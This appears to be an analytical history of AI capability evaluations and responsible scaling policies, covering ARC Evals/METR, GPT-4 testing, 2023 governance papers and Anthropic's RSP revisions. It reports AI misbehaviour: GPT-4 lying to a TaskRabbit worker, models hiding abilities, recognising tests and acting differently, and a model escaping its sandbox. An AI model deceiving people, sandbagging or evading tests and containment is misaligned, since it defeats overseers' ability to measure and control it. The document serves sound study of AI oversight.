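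By 2024 she saw more limits to this. In training by trial and error, a model can keep an ability hidden by never attempting the task, because developers then have no success to reward. She guessed that existing models could do this if told to. Training on worked examples avoids the problem, but producing them may be impossible for abilities beyond any human, or for tasks that a model can do only in a way people don't know about. She didn't think the models of 2024 were capable of deliberate scheming, and worried more that evaluators would fail to find out how to get a model's best performance.

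### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to several early versions of GPT-4 and described the tests in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The evaluators connected the model to a program that ran the model's commands on a server and returned the results. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It had a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider. Whenever an action might have done real harm, a researcher made up the outcome. If the model sent an email, for example, a member of the team received it and wrote a reply.

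The evaluators sometimes helped GPT-4. It was bad at using websites, but they expected better tools for this soon, so a person followed its instructions and described each page to it. They also corrected mistakes that they thought further training would remove, such as forgetting an earlier instruction, to see whether the model could then finish the task. It usually got stuck on something else. This gave the team some margin for error, since the model failed even with help it wouldn't have had in the outside world.

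According to OpenAI, these preliminary tests found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But the evaluators could not fine-tune the model, and they never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version. Without fine-tuning, the team's best-known evaluation lacked the main protection against underestimating a model. ARC Evals said that in this period it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

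In the best-known episode of the evaluation, GPT-4 was trying to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and then claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody. Barnes told Filan that her team had been "messing around" and hadn't considered the result significant. The episode shows that GPT-4 could choose to lie when a lie helped with its task, but it isn't evidence that the model could have devised the plan alone.

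Later in 2023 the team published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others. The team again did not fine-tune the models, and expected that doing so could make the agents considerably more competent. They did not claim to have found an upper limit on what the models could do. Nor did they claim that their results ruled out replication by the next generation of models, unless those models were also tested during training. They warned that once a model could replicate, it might become much harder to put limits on what else it could do.

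The team doesn't seem to have badly underestimated GPT-4. Before the release, it forecast how soon members of the public would get the model to do things the evaluators had thought impossible. Barnes said in 2024 that this had happened less than the team expected.

### Cost, subjectivity and dangerous knowledge

Barnes thought high-effort testing was affordable. Her slides suggested spending about 1% of a model's training cost on evaluating it, or $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. This is persuasive if money is the main constraint, but skilled people may be scarcer. Barnes later found that tasks only a few experts could do were the hardest to build and check, and evaluators need such tasks to test the strongest models.

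Barnes considered subjectivity a harder problem than cost. A person had to invent the simulated outcomes, decide when to help the model and sometimes judge whether it had succeeded. An auditor might therefore be lenient with a company they liked. Barnes wanted detailed written procedures that left the auditor little room for choice, but she accepted that some trust would always be necessary. Even a clear procedure can produce a misleading result. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried one of her team's later tasks scored nothing after spending all the available time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. A model could also fail for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

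ARC Evals, now METR, accepts no payment for assessing AI companies' risks, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency. METR still needs the companies' permission to test models before release, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

The tests could also do harm by showing startups or criminals what models are capable of, or by giving developers a score for dangerous capabilities that they then try to raise. Barnes planned to have people outside the project review its risks, and to keep techniques and newly discovered capabilities private by default. Keeping these private makes misuse less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluators' work, which they would want to do before accepting a test as the basis for a rule.

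A model could also cause damage during the test. In 2023, people at ARC argued that releasing GPT-4 was far more likely to lead to a takeover than testing it, and that underestimating a model was the greater danger. That argument was reasonable for a model that could hardly edit a file, but it has been less reassuring since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in an evaluation.

### Standards first, laws afterward

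Barnes wanted to write good standards before policymakers became heavily involved, get a few friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them mandatory. She reasoned that officials would be glad to use ready-made standards, and that the resulting rules would better target the real danger. Karnofsky had described a similar sequence in December 2022.

She thought companies would agree because no reasonable developer wants to build something that kills everyone. She thought they hesitated mainly because existing measurements were poor and they didn't trust auditors. A company that doesn't expect its models to become dangerous soon also gives up little by making a conditional promise, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree about what to do if a test finds it. But a company that signs because it expects to give up nothing may try to back out once that proves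 wrong.

ARC Evals suggested what the standards might require of a model that could replicate itself. The developer would have to protect it well against theft, monitor it closely enough to catch unintended actions quickly, and show that it consistently did what its developers and users intended. In early 2023, the team wasn't sure it would establish any standards, but Barnes thought trying was worthwhile, partly because it would show how willing companies were to agree. Companies later turned this outline into written commitments in their responsible scaling policies.

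### What later replication tests found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes results from RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to replicate, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 had an average success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

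This doesn't mean that those models had a 60% chance of replicating, because a model would have to complete every step of the process without anyone noticing. With four independent steps and a 60% chance at each, it would complete all of them only 13% of the time, although it might do better if it could retry. The models did best at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tests are also simpler than the real actions, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions.

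In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion about the broader set of abilities that could let AI systems escape human control. Models had shown rudimentary forms of these abilities in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not yet combine the abilities reliably over long periods. The Hugging Face attack five months later made that assessment dated, although the agents involved weren't replicating.

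The British results support Barnes's expectation that replication skills would develop in stages, giving people time to react, but they don't show what average score should trigger new safeguards. By 2024, METR had shifted its attention to testing whether models could do what a research engineer at a leading AI company does in a day or a few days. A model that greatly accelerated AI research could bring every other danger closer, including any that evaluators hadn't thought of. Barnes didn't consider this a threat model in itself, and saw it more as a way to judge how much time was left before a real threat appeared.

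### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough in a study by Needham and colleagues that, given one record of an AI agent in a test and one of an agent in real use, it would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 95% of the time. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the researchers proposed measuring this ability separately, because an unaligned model that recognized a test could hide dangerous behavior.

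There is less evidence that models deliberately fail tests than that they recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, a model noticed the test and acted differently. But the monitor could have missed a model that left its intentions out of its written reasoning. The institute confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, and found this harder to detect on more difficult tasks, where it looks much like an honest mistake. Detectors that read a model's internal activity worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a complex task.

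The evidence that awareness distorts tests of alignment is stronger. OpenAI has said that awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral evaluations of alignment. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond strategically when they recognize a test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, awareness was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR was uncertain whether to accept the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. The post adds that researchers who examined the internals of a later model, Mythos, found that it recognized tests without mentioning this in its reasoning.

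Fine-tuning can help evaluators test a model's ability because it may draw out a skill that the model was withholding. It doesn't help as much with testing alignment, where evaluators want to know what the model would choose to do if it thought nobody was testing it. If they train the model to behave well, they learn only that it can behave well. This was a good reason for ARC Evals to begin with ability. But as models get better at the tasks involved in replication, developers will be less able to rely on models being unable to replicate. They will need evidence about alignment, which is hard to trust when a model can tell that it is being tested.

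Barnes told Filan that she worried less about a model that hid everything perfectly than about strange results that might come from either bad intentions or ordinary training faults. She feared that people would see such results without having decided beforehand which ones should make them stop.

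## Evaluations in the academic and think-tank papers of 2023

Between May and October 2023, researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks published five papers on what should happen when a test finds something dangerous. Their proposals covered decisions inside a single company, agreements between rival companies, and laws.

### Tying tests to a company's decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed two kinds of test for general-purpose models. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to. The paper's examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and the outbreak of a war between states.

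"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities. One was self-proliferation, its term for the ability to replicate, which was ARC Evals' threshold. The others included hacking, deception, political strategy, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. The paper suggested that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave as intended.

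Shevlane and colleagues expected that evidence to be the hardest part. Like Barnes, they thought a model's statements about being shut down revealed little. They recommended testing models in many settings, including tempting ones, and studying their internal workings.

Before training a new model, the developer would test earlier and smaller models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It would repeat the tests at intervals during training, and if the results were worrying enough, it would pause, change its methods or train a weaker model instead. Before release, the developer and outsiders would test the finished model, perhaps for a minimum period required by law. After release, the developer would monitor how people used the model and test it again after significant updates.

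Two of the smaller recommendations look especially sensible now. One is that companies consider testing a model before their own programmers use it, because it could insert subtle weaknesses into their code. In 2026, OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox during a staff trial, which shows that internal use can be risky. The other is that companies avoid firm promises to investors about release dates and have other work ready for their computers in case they need to stop a training run. Both steps make it easier to pause. But Shevlane and colleagues didn't say how bad a result had to be before a company should pause.

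### From company practice to licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued that companies' own rules would probably not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted copies online.

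"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards. Regulators would monitor companies through registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would enforce the standards with measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licenses.

The standards would tie each model's release to its assessed risk.

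| Assessed risk | Example of a model | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights | Limits who can obtain the weights and watches carefully, perhaps for 12 months |
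| Severe risk, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them | Checks users' identities, restricts uses and monitors strictly |
| Severe risk that nobody can confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keeps it unreleased and secure, and considers deleting it |

A government could require a license to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. The case for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use it internally without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggested initially exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10^26 calculations, possibly more than anyone had used before. They considered lowering this threshold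 over time, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing power, and a fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly dangerous models.

### What the experts agreed on

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. They hoped companies would adopt the most widely supported practices, which could later become formal standards and then law, much as Barnes and Karnofsky had proposed. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied between April 26 and May 8. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

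| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other companies | 1.7 |
| Pause development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before release | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
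| Tell other companies before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) supported assessing risks before deployment, and the same number supported dangerous-capability evaluations. Nobody disagreed with either practice. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would have supported each practice.

The choice of people to invite is a bigger weakness. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at the companies in question, which included Microsoft and Meta. They agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. That may reflect real concern about the technology, but the statements may also have been easier for them to endorse because many described things companies already did or planned to do.

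The statements were also deliberately general. Someone can agree that a company should pause if a model has "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" without agreeing that any particular model has them. Company staff averaged 1.4 on the pause statement and everyone else averaged 1.9, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The low rating for avoiding big jumps in capability is awkward for a program that relies on gradual progress to provide warnings. That statement also drew the most disagreement of any, from 16.2% of those who answered. Respondents were more supportive of companies sharing news of accidents than news of upcoming products, which is somewhat encouraging for a scheme in which rivals are supposed to warn each other.

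### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, published in the autumn of 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
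3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models and withhold related research.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, so it has a reason not to look too hard for problems. If its rivals have to pause too, it loses less by reporting problems honestly. But somebody has to decide which models are similar. If the definition is too narrow, rivals carry on, and if it is too broad, one failed test can stop most of the industry. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because a general pause would hold back the leaders. Companies that hadn't joined could also keep going, the difficulty Karnofsky later emphasized.

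Alaga and Schuett considered four versions. Felstead, a lawyer, assessed how each would fare under American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

| Version | What companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have outsiders test their models, report failures to each other and pause | Considerable |
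| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor, promising to pause if any company's model fails | Some, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| Legal requirement | Compliance with a law or regulation | None |

Courts usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without weighing its benefits. They may make an exception for an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, but a company couldn't count on that. Private businesses can also sue under antitrust law, so a government promise not to prosecute wouldn't remove the risk. The safest versions of the scheme are the one without any commitment and the one that needs legislation. A binding scheme between companies would therefore probably need help from lawmakers, even if every company wanted to join.

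OpenAI's charter was a partial precedent. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify, and that assisting one might require an agreement that breaks antitrust law.

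### An appeal from leading academics

In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) called for similar measures. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, and their 22 co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, so that they could test for dangers such as self-replication, hacking and helping people make pandemic pathogens. For exceptionally capable systems, it said governments should be ready to require licenses, halt development and demand security that could withstand state-backed hackers. Until such rules existed, it called for companies to promptly publish if-then commitments, which state the safety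 measures they will take if they find specific "red-line" capabilities, and for outsiders to examine these commitments.

Bengio and colleagues also asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That money could fund work such as Bowman's study of scalable oversight or Shevlane's proposed alignment tests. It would also address a problem with using tests as triggers, since a company can stop when it finds a danger and still have no idea how to make the model safe.

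### Who wrote the papers

The authors' listed affiliations show how close much of this work was to the industry.

| Paper | Authors | Affiliations with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | 21 | Google DeepMind (10), OpenAI (2), Anthropic (1) |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 24 | OpenAI (4), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft (1), Cohere For AI (1) |
| Schuett and colleagues | 7 | None; all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank |
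| Bengio and colleagues | 24 | None |

ARC's clearest link is with *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. Christiano co-wrote it, its acknowledgements include Barnes, and it cites her team's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as early examples. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* and also answered the survey, as did Carl Shulman. This shows that the foundation's staff took part in the discussion, not that it paid for the papers.

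Seven people wrote both *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and *Frontier AI Regulation*. One of them, Anderljung, also co-wrote the survey. Schuett co-wrote the survey, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Coordinated pausing*. Of the 33 survey respondents who agreed to be named, 11 co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, *Frontier AI Regulation* or both. The survey therefore provides little independent support for those two papers, because some of the experts were endorsing ideas they were helping to develop.

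The academic appeal is more independent, but not entirely. Bengio had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, where she listed OpenAI among her affiliations. Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a mandate from the Bletchley summit.

Anderljung and colleagues state that being listed as an author doesn't imply support for every claim. Some of them preferred a different definition of frontier AI, one that covered any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, so that a regulator wouldn't need to judge whether a model was dangerous before deciding whether the rules applied to it.

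### What came from older fields

Much of the program predates worries about AI takeover. Governments already license banks, airlines, power stations and drug manufacturers. A license to develop AI would be more unusual than a license to sell it, so Anderljung and colleagues looked for cases in which people also need permission at the research stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before a test flight. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, assess security risks and submit to inspections.

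They took their ideas about international cooperation from nuclear policy. They suggested that leading countries could give developing countries cheaper access to AI in return for help in preventing its spread, as some had done with nuclear technology. Shevlane and colleagues compared some research on dangerous models with gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. They thought such AI research might require very high security.

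The survey's proposals for managing a company draw more on corporate audit and risk management, and include a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board, and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Two other proposals, red-teaming and paying outsiders who report flaws, were already common in computer security. Schuett and colleagues suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from aviation and nuclear power, because their sample leaned heavily toward people already working on AGI.

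So ARC Evals contributed a particular test and helped show that outsiders could run it, but it didn't invent the idea that a product should pass a safety test before its maker can sell it. The older examples also make AI regulation look easier than it is. Aircraft engineers understand fairly well why aircraft crash, but in 2023 nobody could say which score on an AI test meant that a model was close to causing a disaster.

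### Capture, open models and immature tests

One objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger is obvious when the industry has most of the expertise and helps write the proposals. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger and recommended independent experts, a wide range of participants in rulemaking, rotation of regulators between jobs, and a waiting period before regulators can work for companies they have regulated. They also wanted subsidies to help small developers comply, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their market position.

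Even with these measures, a license could favor established companies without anyone lobbying for an advantage. *Certified Safe* (2024), an analysis of approval rules for AI, observes that firms with many products are likely to get approval faster and with less evidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the risk of capture in its case against a central AI regulator, and adds that capture doesn't require corruption.

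*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats the risk of regulatory capture as a reason to regulate early, since a few dominant companies will have a lot to gain from lobbying. This is a good argument against waiting, but an early regulator would know less and depend more on the companies for advice. The risk of capture seems a stronger reason to keep tests and auditors independent than to have no rules.

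Another objection is that the rules would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models. They compared delaying a release to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has time to fix it. A company that finds a problem in a model on its own servers can restrict access or switch the model off, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

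The comparison is weaker if nobody knows how to repair the model, because the delay may never end. The rules could also cover more models than the 10^26 threshold suggests. Somebody could download a model just below the threshold and train it further, so Anderljung and colleagues considered minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much computing power. A 2024 estimate cited in *Certified Safe* put the largest known model at roughly 10^25. A rule for open models might therefore have applied to some of the best models of the time, although the licensing rule applied to none of them. In the survey, 13.7% of respondents disagreed that companies should withhold powerful models from open release until they could show that releasing them openly was safe, which made the statement one of the more disputed.

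The tests were immature. Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to be more standardized, less reliant on the evaluator's judgment, and much better at showing whether a model really had a dangerous ability. They warned that hasty laws could lock in poor methods, so governments should first invest in better tests and then regularly update the requirements. In May, Shevlane and colleagues had already called tests necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much trust in them could lead companies to deploy dangerous models.

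Better tests can also lose their value once companies have to pass them. A developer might train a model on the test questions by accident, or do so on purpose, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests secret. Even if nobody cheats, developers who keep discarding models that fail may end up favoring training methods that produce deceptive models.

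The effect of the four risk levels in *Frontier AI Regulation* depends heavily on how a regulator treats unclear results. If evaluators find no severe risk but remain quite uncertain, the developer can release the model with some restrictions, and regulators could reclassify it as safe after a year without clear evidence of danger. This seems reasonable for misuse that would show up quickly, but it is much less safe for a model that can recognize a test or that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that the model was safe before release, but in 2023 nobody knew what would count as adequate proof for a highly capable model.

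## How responsible scaling policies were designed

Karnofsky and ARC Evals urged companies to write their own rules, while academics and think tanks were proposing rules for governments to impose. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop building or releasing stronger models until those protections improve.

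METR published the main early account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on September 26, 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

Anthropic had published its responsible scaling policy a week before METR wrote about the idea, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator had also used the phrase publicly. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about such policies, and cited these three in a footnote. METR's account is better evidence of its influence than a resemblance between documents, but it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's policy came from METR's advice.

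### The five components

METR wanted every policy to cover five things. Its main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed to make a weapon. METR described the protections and response for this case in some detail. The evaluation and accountability entries below apply its general requirements to the same case.

| Component | What the developer has to decide | In the bioweapons example |
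|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | The model gives substantial help to people who lack the expertise to build a weapon |
| Protections | Which safeguards it needs to contain the danger | Nobody, including staff, can get the model to help with weapons, and nobody can steal its weights |
| Evaluation | How it will catch early warning signs | Testers regularly measure how much the model helps with relevant laboratory work, and raise the alarm before it reaches the limit |
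| Response | Whether it will pause if the safeguards aren't ready | It keeps the model out of use, stops developing others like it, or both |
| Accountability | How other people can tell whether it is keeping its word | Outsiders can check and criticize the results, and the company can't quietly move the limit |

The right response depends on which safeguard is missing. If users can still trick the model into helping them, the company can't deploy it, even to its own staff, but can continue its research. If thieves could take the weights, filters on the company's service don't help, because a thief can run the model without them. The company then has to secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing more models with the same ability. METR pointed out that this ability would probably arrive with very useful ones, for instance in medicine, so a company would have a commercial reason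 to solve both problems and go on selling the model.

METR expected some capabilities to require much stronger protections. If an AI system could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly bring that danger closer, adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule. METR wrote that a policy might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

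The team hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare the policies and find their weaknesses, and that regulators could later build on the results. The team also worried that the tests might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms. Adoption went roughly as the team had hoped, but more slowly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies had followed Anthropic with similar frameworks by early 2026.

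### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Each biosafety level requires stricter containment than the one below, from level 1 for organisms unlikely to make healthy people ill to level 4 for viruses such as Ebola.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define each level before it built models at the level below.

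The comparison with biology is weak because a virologist usually knows which virus is in the freezer before choosing a laboratory, while an AI company has to find out what a new model can do. Anthropic therefore built in a safety margin. It would repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and design them to give a warning when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If one model fell just short of triggering the warning, a model with four times the effective compute would be about two thirds of the way to the dangerous level, so the next tests would give the warning in time.

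This works only if danger grows predictably with effective compute, and Anthropic soon found that it couldn't predict this confidently. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported that it had not designed the tests in one area around the sixfold margin, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that one round had finished three days late. It judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, since a test that understates a model's ability defeats the purpose of the limit.

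Version 2.0, which took effect that month, loosened the method. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped its fixed tests and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reason, that tests go out of date quickly, was sensible, but outsiders can check a test score more easily than an argument.

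The same revision removed autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level originally specified, didn't call for ASL-3 protection. A model that reached that level would now prompt more testing and faster preparation. ARC Evals had chosen to test this ability first, but it lost its original role in the leading policy after 13 months. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

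In March 2025 the company also dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Then in May, the month it activated ASL-3 protections, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from a dishonest employee. That may be right, but changing a requirement just as the company had to meet it invites suspicion. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at Anthropic had thought ASL-3 would stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, and that stopping them had been unrealistic in the time available.

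### The escape clause

METR recognized that responsible scaling policies could increase the danger to the world if careful developers slowed down as promised while careless ones hurried. It therefore suggested that a policy let its developer continue past the policy's limits, but only if the developer believed that other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

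This exception writes the minefield argument into the policy, and it has the same weakness, because each developer judges for itself how reckless the others are. METR responded by making the exception embarrassing to use. A developer that invokes it has to announce that its product might cause an immediate catastrophe, which few executives would do casually.

Companies might also be unable to declare an emergency honestly. METR assumed that tests would clearly show when a model had become dangerous, which Karnofsky now thinks was a mistake. In what he calls the "grey zone", a company has reached its limit, but the evidence is too inconclusive to convince others that there is an emergency.

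Anthropic included an exception from the beginning, but changed its scope. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then press the American government to regulate. Ordinary competition could bring this about, whereas the emergency in version 1.0 might never arise. In the old policy this exception appeared in a footnote.

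### Version 3.0

The main text gave a different impression. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* opened by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it doesn't consider binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous it believes its models are.

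It still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which could automate the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
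| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind with weaker safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic therefore promises to wait where waiting would disadvantage it least. This is the right policy under the minefield argument, but Anthropic makes no such promise in the fourth situation, which it has described as likely enough to prepare for.

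Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had argued for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that the old policy had worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable target. For example, Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams that had other priorities. He thought this would not have happened without something like the RSP, but he remained unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

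People generally understood the old policy's next level to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Finding that a model had reached those abilities could therefore be extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call so far.

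This is a serious objection to any policy in which a company measures itself against a limit that could stop its work. One remedy is to weaken the consequence. Another is to have someone else do the measuring, as Barnes and Karnofsky both wanted in 2023. Version 3 moves toward the second remedy by requiring Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer still decide whether to go ahead.

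### What the policies had promised

Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies. The three core goals he named were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to let regulators see which practices worked, and to build agreement about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it. He argued that none of these goals required unbreakable promises.

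The 2023 post largely supports him. METR described the policies as a way to decide which safeguards to build first and as practice for regulation, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR gave the passage about that expectation its current wording a month later, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for laws. The escape clause also fits his account, since a team that mainly wanted one company to pause would be unlikely to explain when that company could keep going.

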